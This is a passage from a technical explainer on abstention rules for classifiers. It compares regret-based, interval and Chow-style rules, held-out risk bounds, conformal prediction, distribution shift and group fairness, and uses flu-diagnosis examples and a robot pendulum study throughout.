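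With two classes, a lower-bound threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as interval dominance, which *Partial-Label Learning with a Reject Option* (2024) uses as an abstention rule. This threshold ensures that the chosen label is the more probable one, but that label may still be wrong almost half the time.

### Regret against a predictor that knows the truth

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes a rule that abstains only when a shortage of data is likely to make the predicted label worse. The paper compares the program with an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities but not the label. Regret is the difference between their expected losses. If the ideal predictor would be wrong 40% of the time and the program 45%, the regret is 0.05.

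For a yes-or-no label, the calculation is short. Let θ be a possible value of the true probability of flu, and suppose the program answers "flu". The program is wrong with probability 1 − θ. The ideal predictor gives the same label if θ is at least 0.5, so there is no regret. If θ is below 0.5, the ideal predictor answers "not flu" and is wrong with probability θ, so the regret is (1 − θ) − θ, or 1 − 2θ. Averaging over all the values that the data leave plausible gives

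E = average of max(0, 1 − 2θ).

Only values on the other side of one half contribute to E, and those close to one half contribute little. For any number of classes, E is the average over θ of the highest class probability, minus the highest of the averaged class probabilities.

Let g be the cost of an abstention in this comparison. (Franc and Paplham write δ, the usual symbol for the failure probability.) The program pays its regret if it answers and g if it abstains, and the aim is to minimize the expected total. The proof has two steps:

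1. Fix the set of inputs that the program answers. The ideal predictor's cost does not depend on the program's labels, so the program minimizes regret by minimizing its own expected cost. It should therefore give the label with the highest average probability, as in ordinary Bayesian classification.
2. With the labels settled, answering an input costs E on average and abstaining costs g. The program should answer if E ≤ g and abstain otherwise.

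The program's total uncertainty is its expected error probability. This is the sum of E, the epistemic part, and the ideal predictor's expected error probability, the aleatoric part. A Bayesian version of Chow's rule compares the total with c, while the epistemic rule compares only E with g.

E can fall very quickly. If all probabilities are equally plausible at the start, E is 0.25 with no data, 0.083 after one patient with flu, and 0.031 after two patients who both have flu. With g = 0.05, the program would answer after the second patient, although "flu" would still have a 25% chance of being wrong. The lower-bound rule with a threshold of 0.8 would require at least 16 patients.

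### Four rules on three cases

Suppose first that the data leave two equally likely values for the probability of flu, 0.9 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so either label has a total uncertainty of 0.5. Someone who knew the true value would choose the more probable label and be wrong only 10% of the time, so the expected regret is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

If the probability is known to be exactly 0.5, total uncertainty is again 0.5, but regret is zero because nobody could do better with the same information. If the probability could be either 0.6 or 1.0, "flu" has an average error probability of 0.2, but it is the better label in both cases, so regret is again zero.

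The table treats the lowest and highest possible values as the ends of the interval.

| | 0.9 or 0.1 | Known 0.5 | 0.6 or 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected regret | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Width of interval | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lower end for "flu" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chow's rule, c = 0.25 | Abstain | Abstain | Answer |
| Width limit of 0.3 | Abstain | Answer | Abstain |
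| Lower bound of 0.75 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |
| Epistemic rule, g = 0.1 | Abstain | Answer | Answer |

Real patient counts can produce the same patterns. With five flu cases among ten patients, every rule abstains at these settings. With 50 out of 100, the Wilson interval is only 0.19 wide and the expected regret is about 0.04, so the width rule and the epistemic rule both answer, even though the label is no better than a coin flip. With three out of three, Chow's rule and the epistemic rule answer, while the other two abstain.

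Abstention should depend on whether values inside the interval would lead to different decisions, and on how much would be lost by making the wrong one. Width alone is a poor criterion, because a program that relies on it will guess when the probability is known to be 0.5 and abstain when both possible values favour flu. With a threshold of 0.75, an interval from 0.80 to 0.99 supports an answer and one from 0.45 to 0.55 does not, even though the first is nearly twice as wide.

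The decision can include abstaining as well as choosing a label. Franc and Paplham's ideal predictor always answers, so it has no advantage over the program when the probability is 0.6 or 1.0. If it could also abstain at a loss of 0.25, it would do so at 0.6, where a label has an expected loss of 0.4, and answer at 1.0. Its average loss would be 0.125, compared with 0.2 for a program that always answers "flu". Knowing the true value would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.075. By the same calculation, the reduction would be 0.15 when the value is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when it is known to be 0.5. Decision analysts call this reduction the expected value of perfect information. It supports some caution in the third case, which the epistemic rule treats as settled.

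The bound that Kotelevskii and colleagues use for epistemic uncertainty errs in the opposite direction. They replace the regret with 2|p̂ − p|, which is never smaller than the regret and is easier to estimate, but it also counts errors that do not change the label. If the estimate is 0.8 and the true probability is 0.6 or 1.0, the bound is 0.4 although the regret is zero. The bound therefore behaves more like a measure of interval width.

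An interval bounds the regret even without a distribution over its values. With two classes, if the interval for the chosen label's probability has lower end ℓ, the largest possible regret is max(0, 1 − 2ℓ). Keeping it to at most g requires ℓ ≥ (1 − g)/2. The cautious version of the epistemic rule is therefore a lower-bound rule with a threshold of 0.5 or slightly less. If a wrong label is dangerous, the threshold should be much higher.

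### Whether noise is a reason to abstain

Under the epistemic rule, the program answers noisy cases because abstaining would not bring it any closer to the ideal predictor. That makes sense if the fallback has the same information as the program but more experience. Suppose a trainee can refer a case to a specialist who reads the same chart. On a case that is truly 50–50, the specialist will also be wrong half the time, so a referral wastes her time. If the trainee has seen too few similar cases, the specialist may well do better, and her experience could reduce the error by at most the expected regret.

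A safety-minded user often has a fallback that doesn't depend on the same information. A doctor can order a lab test, and a machine can stop. The robot of Baumann and Schön can identify the weight by moving the pendulum. If two weights look identical to the camera, more photographs will only confirm that each has a probability of 0.5. Under the epistemic rule, the robot would then guess and be wrong half the time, even though it could move the pendulum to find out. The lower-bound rule suits this robot better.

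Chow's rule is enough when there are many similar examples and the costs are known, since the interval adds little in that case. A width limit can be useful when the program reports a probability and other people make the decision. Two patients may want treatment at different levels of risk, and a narrow interval is useful to both. When the program reports labels, it can reasonably combine two of the rules, using the lower bound to decide whether to withhold a label and the expected regret to choose what to do next. High regret is a reason to collect more examples, while low regret is a reason to take a different measurement or use a safe default.

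None of these rules is reliable if the model is wrong in a way that the interval doesn't reflect. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity rejection, for inputs where the model cannot recover the true relationship, from novelty rejection, for inputs unlike the training data. One cause of ambiguity is a model that is too simple. If every candidate model has a straight boundary and the true one is curved, the candidates can all predict the same wrong label. The calculated regret is then close to zero, because the supposedly ideal predictor also has a straight boundary.

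### The test on cubic curves

Franc and Paplham tested the epistemic rule on simulated data. In each trial, they drew a random cubic curve, generated noisy measurements of it and fitted a Bayesian model. Most inputs lay between −2 and 2, and the noise variance rose steadily with the input, from about 1.5 at −2 to 2.7 at 0 and 4.1 at 2. They compared abstention based on epistemic uncertainty, on total uncertainty and on the noise level implied by an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit. For several training-set sizes, they computed the area under the curve of average regret on answered inputs against coverage, then averaged it over 3,000 trials.

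The epistemic rule had the lowest regret at every training-set size. With few examples, total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of it was epistemic. With more examples, noise made up most of the total, and abstaining by total uncertainty reduced regret about as little as abstaining by noise alone. This is probably because the noisiest inputs were all on the right, while the curve was poorly known at both ends, where examples were rare.

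The result confirms the theory but is weak evidence for using the rule in practice. The model knew the correct type of curve, the distribution the curves came from and the exact noise level. The score was regret, which the epistemic rule is designed to minimize. A score that counted all errors would have favoured total uncertainty. Franc and Paplham describe the test as an initial validation and leave real tasks to future work.

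The task was also regression, so the experiment could not test the rule's main advantage over a width limit in classification, which is that it ignores uncertainty that would leave the label unchanged. With squared error, any shift in the curve changes the best prediction. The expected regret is therefore the variance of the predicted mean, which makes the epistemic rule itself a limit on a kind of width.

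### Combining the two kinds of uncertainty

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, a 2026 follow-up by Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, including Franc, considers users who want to limit both errors and regret. Let A be the ideal predictor's true error probability at an input and E the program's true regret there. Each answered case adds A + E to the expected errors and E to the regret. If the user weights errors by m and regret by k, the case adds m(A + E) + kE, or mA + (m + k)E, to the weighted total. The best rule is therefore to answer when a weighted sum of A and E is below a threshold, with E weighted at least as heavily as A. Equal weights on A and E give a limit on total uncertainty, as in Chow's rule, and putting all the weight on E gives the epistemic rule.

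Measuring A and E on real data requires the true class probabilities. Paplhám and colleagues approximated these with data sets in which several people had labelled each image, including one with about 50 labels for each of 10,000 photographs. If 40 of 50 people labelled a photograph "cat", the researchers took the probability of "cat" to be 0.8. They compared 14 methods of estimating uncertainty. On most data sets, total error and regret ranked the images similarly, so it made little difference which one a rule was designed to limit. The rankings differed more when the networks had trained on the full set of human labels for each image, because regret then made up less of the remaining error.

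Weighting the estimates of A and E separately helped only slightly, even on two data sets where the two clearly differed. With its best weighting, the typical method scored 0.40 and 0.28, where 0 is the best possible result and 1 is random abstention. These scores were only 4% and 9% lower than with the best single estimate. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the weights and thresholds on the test images. For now, better estimates of A and E would probably improve abstention more than a better way of combining them.

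Regret is also an imperfect guide to which examples to label next. Paplhám and colleagues selected new training images by their true regret, which a real system could not know. On most of the image collections they tested, the retrained model did about as well as, or worse than, one retrained on randomly chosen images. Selecting by simpler scores, such as how evenly the network spread its probabilities over the classes, generally worked better. High regret means the current model does badly on an image, but if that image is unusual, labelling it may do little to improve the model's predictions on others.

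## Checking an abstention rule on held-out cases

The intervals in earlier sections depend on assumptions that a user often cannot check, such as a limit on how steeply the true probability may change. Held-out cases, which are labelled examples kept out of training, allow a more direct test. The user runs the classifier and its abstention rule on them and counts the errors among the cases it answers. The resulting error rate, like the intervals, is estimated from a limited sample, and abstention makes that sample smaller. If the classifier answers 30% of cases, 1,000 held-out patients leave only 300 for estimating the selective risk.

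### The risk–coverage curve

Most abstention rules give each case a confidence score and let the classifier answer only if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk. The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every threshold. It can be drawn by sorting the held-out cases from most to least confident and calculating the cumulative error rate after each one. For example, if the classifier is wrong only on the seventh and ninth of ten sorted cases, the risk is zero up to 60% coverage, 14% at 70%, 22% at 90% and 20% at 100%.

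The right end of the curve is the classifier's ordinary error rate, here 20%. If the score were unrelated to errors, the curve would be roughly flat at that level. If the score ranked every error last, the curve would stay at zero up to a coverage of 80% and then rise to 20%. A user who can tolerate a certain risk looks for the highest coverage at which the curve stays below that risk.

The curve can also show which of two scores is better. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) compared two scores for the same image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The first was the network's highest output, and the second was how much that output varied when they repeatedly switched off random parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two collections of smaller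 images, the curves for the two scores were almost identical.

Even a classifier that knows the true probabilities may have to abstain often. Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava (2024), in *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal*, give an example in which the measurements for two classes follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. The best classifier that always answers is wrong 15.9% of the time. To lower the error rate to 5% among the cases it answers, it has to abstain where the curves overlap, which by direct calculation is about 43% of cases. That is a large share, though Ndaoud and colleagues stress that a small share of abstentions is often enough.

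The left end of a measured curve is the least reliable part because it depends on the fewest cases. In the ten-case example, the risk of zero at 60% coverage is based on six cases, all answered correctly.

### When no errors turn up

Suppose the program answers m held-out cases and gets them all right. If its true selective risk were b, it would have a perfect record with probability (1 − b)ᵐ. The 95% upper bound is the value of b at which this probability falls to 0.05:

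b = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, which is 2.996. With 30 correct answers out of 30, the true error rate could still be as high as 9.5%. With 300 out of 300, the bound is 1%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%.

Each error raises the number of cases needed. The table gives the smallest number of answered cases for which the 95% upper bound is at most 5% or 1%.

| Errors found | Cases for a 5% bound | Cases for a 1% bound |
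|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

All 299 cases must be answered ones, so a program that answers 30% of cases needs about 1,000 held-out cases, and one that answers 10% needs about 3,000. A stricter threshold may lower the true risk but still make it harder to prove that the risk is low, because the program answers fewer of the held-out cases.

A good program can also fail the test by chance. If its true selective risk is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of giving 299 correct answers in a row. Someone who wants to prove a risk below 1% should therefore collect many more cases than the minimum.

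### Searching for a threshold

Users normally want to choose the threshold as well as test it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central calibration problem as choosing a threshold that meets a risk limit while letting the model answer as many cases as possible. If users try many thresholds on the held-out cases and keep the best, the error rate measured on those same cases will be too low, because some thresholds will look good by luck.

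Geifman and El-Yaniv correct for this with an upper bound and a short search. If the program makes k errors in m answers, the upper bound b is the solution of

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ(1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j cases out of m. The left-hand side is the chance of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The solution is the upper end of a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, and for k = 0 and δ = 0.05 it is the bound above. With n held-out cases, the search works as follows:

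1. Sort the cases by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the cases at or above the threshold and compute the bound, using δ/t instead of δ, where t is log₂ n rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target risk, try a lower threshold, halfway through the remaining cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Stop after t steps and report the last threshold with its bound.

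The search tests only 10 thresholds on the 1,000 cases, so at δ = 0.05 each bound uses a failure probability of 0.05/10 = 0.005. For 300 answers without an error, this correction raises the upper bound on the error rate from 1.0% to 1.8%. Correcting for all 1,000 possible thresholds would raise it to 3.2%.

The proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, although from the second step on, the choice depends on the labels of the same cases. Strictly, the correction should allow for every threshold the search might have tried. The difference is probably small if the true risk rises steadily as the threshold falls. To avoid the problem, a user can list the thresholds beforehand, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. This procedure needs no correction because it can accept a threshold with too high a risk only if the first such threshold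 on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

The user also has to read the reported bound, because it may be well above the target at the last threshold if the confidence score ranks cases badly.

### The image results from 2017

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the search on two standard networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with δ = 0.001. They used half of the validation images (about 5,000 for the CIFAR collections and 25,000 for ImageNet) to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. In the last row, an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses.

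| Images and network | Target risk | Coverage | Error rate when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 1% | 79% | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 10% | 60% | 9.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5% | 49% | 4.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, five guesses | 2% | 59% | 1.9% |

On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the network misclassified about 6.5% of images when it always answered. Abstaining on a fifth of the images avoided most of these errors. With 100 classes and a target error rate of 2%, the network answered on only 21% of images.

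The published bounds are lower than those the formula gives. For the 1% target on CIFAR-10, the network made about 31 errors on the roughly 3,900 images it answered in the first half. The published bound is 0.99%, but if that were the true error rate, the network would make this few errors about 12% of the time, not 0.1%. Solving the equation with δ = 0.001/13 gives a bound of about 1.5%. By the same calculation, the 2% bound in the last row should be about 2.3%. The error rates in the table are still fair estimates because they come from images not used in the search, but the claim of 99.9% confidence does not hold for these targets.

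Both networks are now old, but the search works with any classifier that has a confidence score. Later work has mainly changed how programs learn to abstain. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) trained the classifier and the abstention rule together instead of adding a threshold to a finished network, and reported a better risk–coverage trade-off on several data sets. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) similarly learns the prediction, the interval and the decision to abstain together for regression, and leaves classification to future work.

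### Conformal prediction as an abstention rule

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed in the late 1990s, returns a set of labels. The user chooses α, the share of sets that may miss the true label, for example 0.1. The common version then has three steps:

1. For each of n held-out cases, compute a score for how badly the true label fits, such as 1 − p̂, where p̂ is the classifier's estimated probability for that label.
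2. Sort the scores and find the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
3. For a new case, put every label with a score of at most q into the set.

If the new case comes from the same population as the held-out ones, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the combined ranking. That score is therefore at most q with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any classifier, though a poor one will produce large sets.

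With two classes, the program can answer if the set contains exactly one label and abstain otherwise. Suppose there are 99 held-out patients and α is 0.1, so q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.65, the set contains every label with an estimated probability of at least 0.35. A patient with a 0.8 probability of flu gets the set {flu}, and one with a 0.6 probability gets both labels, so the program abstains. With this score, the program answers when the highest probability is above 0.65. This has the same form as Chow's rule, but the threshold comes from the held-out cases rather than from the costs.

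A set can also be empty. *Classification with Reject Option* treats an empty set as a novelty rejection, meaning the input is unlike the training data, and a set with both labels as an ambiguity rejection. Whether an empty set indicates novelty depends on the score. If the score is the distance to the nearest example of a class, an input far from all the examples gets an empty set. But if the score is 1 − p̂ and q is 0.3, an ambiguous case, such as a patient with a 0.6 probability of flu, also gets an empty set because neither label's probability reaches 0.7.

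With more classes, a set of two or three labels may still be useful. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes a rule in which the user chooses the largest acceptable set size, and the program abstains if the set is larger than that or empty. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) changes how the program builds the sets so that more contain a single label, which leaves fewer cases for a person to handle.

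### A 90% guarantee and the answered cases

The guarantee is an average over all cases, so the error rate among the answered ones can be much higher. With two classes, a set with both labels always contains the true one, and an empty set never does. All the other misses must come from the sets with one label. *Classification with Reject Option* derives the resulting selective risk:

selective risk = (α − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

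If α is 0.1 and 60% of the sets contain one label while the rest contain both, the program is wrong in 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, of the cases it answers. A user who read "90%" as the accuracy of the answers would expect an error rate of 10%, which is two fifths too low. With more than two classes, larger sets can also omit the true label, so the formula gives an upper limit on the risk instead of its exact value.

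The formula requires no labels for the new cases. Suppose the program processes 1,000 new patients with α = 0.1 and returns 20 empty sets and 700 one-label sets. It should miss about 100 true labels, including 20 from the empty sets, so about 80 of the 700 one-label answers (11%) are probably wrong. The user can repeat this calculation for other values of α before choosing one.

Some levels of coverage can't be reached. *Classification with Reject Option* tested a nearest-neighbour score on data on whether chemicals are biodegradable, starting from 100 examples. No value of α made more than about 40% of the prediction sets contain exactly one label, so the program had to abstain on at least about 60% of cases.

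### How the calibration set limits the guarantee

The guarantee is also an average over possible draws of the held-out cases, which form the calibration set. Once the user has fixed q, the program's sets contain the right label at a particular true rate, which may be above or below 90%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that for independent cases without tied scores, this rate follows a beta distribution with mean 1 − α and variance α(1 − α)/(n + 2). For a 90% target, the standard deviation is about 0.04 with 50 calibration cases and 0.009 with 1,000. It shrinks with the square root of n, like the margins of the earlier intervals.

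Small deviations in the miss rate affect the error rate more once the program abstains. In the example with 700 answers, suppose the calibration set had only 50 cases and the sets miss 14% of true labels instead of 10%. The program then gets about 120 of the 700 answers wrong, which raises the error rate from 11% to 17%. With 1,000 calibration cases, a miss rate one standard deviation away from 10% would change the error rate by only about 1.4 percentage points.

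*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically keep the rate between 0.88 and 0.92. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows in simulations that with 100 cases, the average guarantee poorly predicts the rate a particular program will achieve.

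A user with few cases can ask for a stronger guarantee, that the rate is at least 90% with probability 0.95, but this requires a higher q. With 50 calibration cases, q has to be the 49th smallest score instead of the 46th, and the sets contain the true label about 96% of the time on average. With 1,000 cases, the average only has to be about 91.5%. A program calibrated on 50 cases therefore returns larger sets than one calibrated on 1,000, and will usually abstain more often.

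### Calibrating on the answered cases

Several recent methods provide a guarantee specifically for the cases that the program accepts. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2025) uses two thresholds. The program accepts a case if its confidence score passes the first threshold. The second threshold determines the label sets for accepted cases, and the program sets it using only the held-out cases that pass the first.

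If the program chooses the first threshold from the held-out cases alone, those cases influence the choice and the new case does not. The held-out cases and the new case are then no longer interchangeable, so the ranking argument fails. Xu and colleagues avoid this by computing the threshold from the held-out inputs and the new input together, which does not require the new label. This makes the guarantee exact, but the program has to repeat the calculation for every new case. A faster version reuses one threshold and has a weaker guarantee. In tests on two benchmark data sets, both versions met their targets and performed almost identically.

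The second calibration uses only accepted cases, so its sample is smaller. It requires at least 19 accepted held-out cases if sets may miss the true label 5% of the time, and 99 if they may miss it 1% of the time. With m accepted cases and a permitted miss rate of α, the second threshold may allow at most (m + 1)α − 1 misses, rounded down. The paper's formula appears to round up instead. With 20 accepted cases and α = 0.05, rounding up would allow one miss, and the sets would miss the true label 2/21, or 9.5%, of the time. The difference is negligible with a thousand cases.

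Xu and colleagues control how often the label sets for accepted cases miss the true label, but these sets can still contain several labels. Acting only on the one-label sets is a further selection, which brings back the original problem. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) gives a more general method that picks calibration cases to match whatever rule selected the new case. For a program that must give a single label or none, the threshold search is simpler because it bounds the error rate of the answers directly.

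### When the new cases are different

All these guarantees fail if the new cases come from a different distribution. A clinic might certify a 1% error rate in winter, when most feverish patients have flu, and then use the same threshold in summer, when most have other illnesses. More held-out cases from winter would narrow the interval around the winter error rate, but the summer rate could still lie outside it.

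This objection is serious, and there is only a partial reply to it. One remedy is to score how unusual each input is and abstain when the score exceeds a limit. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024), which deals with automatic controllers, sets this limit by conformal calibration. With 1,000 ordinary cases and the limit at the 961st lowest score, the program flags about 4% of ordinary inputs on average, and between 3% and 5% in about 90% of calibrations.

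The same limit can show that a whole population has changed. If the program normally flags 4% of inputs, it should flag about 4 of the next 100 patients. If the population hasn't changed, the chance that it flags 12 or more is less than one in a thousand, so a clinic that sees that many flags should stop relying on the old threshold and label some recent cases. The check itself requires no new labels, but it detects only changes in the inputs. If patients report the same symptoms as before but a different virus now causes them, the program will not flag more patients than usual.

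If the mix of patients has changed in a known way, the clinic can weight the held-out cases to match. Suppose 80 of 100 held-out patients are young and 20 are old, but half of the new patients are old. Each young patient gets a weight of 0.625 and each old one a weight of 2.5. The weighted sample is about as informative as 64 equally weighted patients, so the bounds widen. The method also assumes that, within each age group, the probability of flu given the symptoms has not changed.

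A third method adjusts the threshold as true labels arrive. *Selective Prediction Intervals* cites adaptive conformal inference, from 2021, as a way to adjust to a population that changes over time. This method is unreliable if true labels arrive only for cases where the system abstains, because there is no feedback on its answers, so someone also has to check a random sample of the answered cases.

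Abstention can become more important after the data distribution shifts. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) points out that intervals may stay valid only by becoming too wide to inform a decision, and that the system then needs a reliable way to abstain.

### Unequal effects on groups

A lower overall error rate can hide a higher one in some group. Suppose a program has learned, mostly from younger adults, that patients without a fever rarely have flu. Older patients with flu more often have a normal temperature, so the program is confident and wrong about many of them. The numbers below are invented to show the effect.

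| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 900 | 100 |
| Errors if it always answers | 90 (10%) | 30 (30%) |
| Cases answered with a threshold | 720 | 40 |
| Errors among these | 14 (2%) | 14 (35%) |

The overall error rate falls from 12% to 3.7%, but the rate for older patients rises from 30% to 35%, and the gap between the groups grows from 20 to 33 percentage points. Abstention lowers a group's error rate only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. For older patients, it removes 53% of the wrong answers and 63% of the right ones, because the wrong answers tend to have narrower uncertainty intervals.

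*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* (2021) notes that, in earlier work, abstention widened accuracy gaps between groups on several real data sets. In that same work, abstention improved accuracy for every group when the models had been trained from the start to have similar accuracy across groups. This suggests correcting the classifier before adding a threshold.

*Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* proposes that scores satisfy sufficiency, which means that cases with the same score have the same distribution of labels whatever group they belong to. For example, nine in ten patients given a 0.9 probability of flu have it, among both young and old. Raising the threshold then removes the less certain cases in each group, and the paper proves that abstention improves performance for every group. Ndaoud and colleagues cite two other remedies, from 2021 and 2024, that turn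 an existing classifier into a fair one with abstention.

Another remedy is to calibrate each group separately. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* shows that if the program computes q from the held-out cases of one group, the guarantee holds within that group. The book also shows that no method can extend the guarantee to every input when inputs vary continuously without further assumptions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* applies control by group to language models.

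Calibrating a separate threshold for each group requires enough cases from every group. With 14 errors in 40 answers, the 95% Wilson interval for older patients runs from 22% to 50%, so this test could not establish that their error rate had risen above 30%. Showing that their error rate is below 1% would take at least 299 answers without an error. If the program answers 40% of older patients and they make up a tenth of all patients, a random sample would need about 7,500 patients. A separate threshold could also lead the program to abstain on almost every older patient. If the fallback is a quick lab test, these patients may get better care than the younger ones, but if it is a two-week wait for a specialist, they face a delay instead of a higher error rate.

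## What the extra data after an abstention cost and return

Abstaining helps only if it leads to something better than a guess. When Baumann and Schön's robot system abstains, it runs a short experiment to identify the correct label, then adds the result to its training data. Each experiment takes machine time but makes later abstentions less likely.

### A pole with an unknown weight

The robot is a Furuta pendulum, a motor-driven arm that swings horizontally and carries a hinged pole. The pole falls over unless a controller keeps moving the arm to balance it. Before each experiment, the researchers used a random number generator to decide whether to attach one of two weights to the pole or leave it bare. The weight changes how the pole moves, so a controller setting that works with one weight may let the pole fall with another.

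A program called SafeOpt searched for the best setting, in this case how strongly the arm reacts to the pole's angle. It tries only settings that it has classified as safe, which depends on the weight. The system therefore first took a smartphone photograph of the weight, reduced it to 32 × 32 grey pixels, and computed an interval for the probability of each weight with the kernel classifier. It then followed these steps:

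1. If the lower end of the interval for one of the weights is above the threshold, accept that weight.
2. Otherwise, make a test movement and compare the pendulum's response with stored recordings for each known weight.
3. If the response matches a known weight, add the photograph to the training data with that label. If it matches none, register a new weight.
4. Let SafeOpt try a setting for the weight found.

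During the test movement, the robot does not yet know which weight it is carrying. It uses a cautious starting controller and adds an oscillation whose frequency changes over time. Baumann and Schön assume they have a starting controller that is safe with every weight. They note that it may still perform very badly, as when a mobile robot avoids collisions by barely moving. But a robot that barely moves may also collect little information about the surface it is on, so the starting controller has to be informative as well as safe.

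### Identifying the weight from its motion

The system compares two recordings by their maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how different two distributions are. It uses a kernel to measure the similarity between individual readings and computes

MMD² = (average similarity within recording 1) + (average similarity within recording 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If both recordings come from the same weight, readings from different recordings are about as similar as readings within one recording, so the result is close to zero. Readings taken 1/200 of a second apart are nearly identical, so Baumann and Schön kept only every 50th reading. On the real pendulum, the system identified the weight correctly every time it made a test movement.

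The formal guarantee for this step is much weaker than that record. It covers only weights whose recordings differ by more than a minimum amount, which shrinks as the recordings get longer. Thinning a recording of 2,500 readings leaves 50. With a failure probability of 0.05, the paper's formula then requires a squared discrepancy above 2.97. For a kernel with similarities between 0 and 1, the squared discrepancy cannot exceed 2, so the guarantee covers no pair of weights.

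Baumann and Schön appear to have counted all 2,500 readings instead. They report that, on that count, the guarantee covers weight two against either alternative, but telling weight one from no weight would take about 350,000 readings. At 200 readings per second, the test movement would last about 29 minutes. If only every 50th reading counted, it would last about 24 hours.

### Intervals after 10, 150 and 312 photographs

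The intervals narrowed steadily as the training data grew. Baumann and Schön show them for ten photographs of each weight condition, after training on the first 10 images, on about 150, and on all 312. The early intervals were so wide that the system always had to make a test movement. With all 312 images, the classifier could identify weight two with a confidence above 70%. The classifier gave a few wrong labels, mostly with the smaller training sets, but their intervals were wide enough that the lower-bound rule would have withheld them. Baumann and Schön do not say whether the ten photographs of each condition were also in the training data. If they were, their intervals would be narrower than those for new photographs.

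The pole never fell during the experiments. If there were 312 experiments, one per image, the 3/m bound puts the true failure rate below about 1%. This is good evidence that the whole system was safe, but weak evidence about the classifier. The paper does not report how often the classifier reached the confidence threshold of 0.8 on the real pendulum. It probably seldom did, since its confidence was only just above 0.7 for the easiest weight. If so, the robot relied on the test movement in nearly every experiment.

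### A thousand simulated runs

The simulation gives better evidence about the classifier because the classifier answered often enough in it to save time. Baumann and Schön varied the mass and length of a simulated pole. The classifier received a measurement of the weight's height, with a random error (standard deviation 0.1), instead of a photograph. They compared three strategies over 1,000 runs each.

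| Strategy | Failures | Machine time |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the weight | 55 | 3.5 hours |
| Identify it every time | 0 | 6.9 hours |
| Identify it when the classifier abstains | 0 | Between the two |

One test movement takes 2,500 readings at 200 per second, or 12.5 seconds, the same as one SafeOpt trial. Identifying the weight every time therefore adds 12,500 seconds, or about 3.5 hours, and avoids 55 failures. That is about 227 seconds of machine time per failure avoided, so identification is worthwhile if a fall takes longer than that to recover from, including repairs. If someone can put the pole back up in one minute, ignoring the weight takes less time overall. If each fall puts the robot out of use for an eight-hour day, ignoring the weight saves 3.5 hours of identification but loses 440 hours of use.

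The break-even point of 227 seconds is an estimate based on 55 failures. The 95% Wilson interval for the failure rate runs from 4.3% to 7.1%, which puts the break-even point between about 176 and 294 seconds. The true range is probably wider because the runs were not independent. SafeOpt chooses each setting based on earlier results, so one misleading result can cause several failures.

The same numbers can be used to choose the threshold. Chow's rule compares the loss from abstaining, here 12.5 seconds, with the loss from a wrong label. Suppose that acting on the wrong weight is as risky as ignoring the weight, so that 5.5% of wrong labels lead to a fall. A threshold of 0.8 is then right if the loss from a fall is about 19 minutes, because a 20% chance of a wrong label has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.055 × 1,136 seconds, or 12.5 seconds. If half of all wrong labels led to a fall, the same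 threshold would be right if the loss from a fall were only 125 seconds. Baumann and Schön treat the threshold as a tuning parameter that depends on the consequences of a wrong label, but do not report how often a wrong weight leads to a fall.

### Similar weights and the threshold

Baumann and Schön also tested thresholds of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, with 2,000 simulated experiments for each. They used five weights this time, with heights of 1, 2, 2.5, 2.75 and 2.875 and the same measurement error of 0.1. How much a higher threshold helped depended on how similar the weights were. The classifier made no mistakes on the weights that were far apart, even at a threshold of 0.5. For the weight at 2.75, it rarely reached even that threshold, and it was often wrong when it did.

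Much of this difficulty would remain with unlimited data. If the five weights are equally likely, calculation shows that no height measurement makes the weight at 2.75 more than 72% probable, because it has close neighbours on both sides. A classifier that knew the true probabilities would therefore never give that label at a threshold of 0.8. For the other weights, it could give the right label in the following share of runs.

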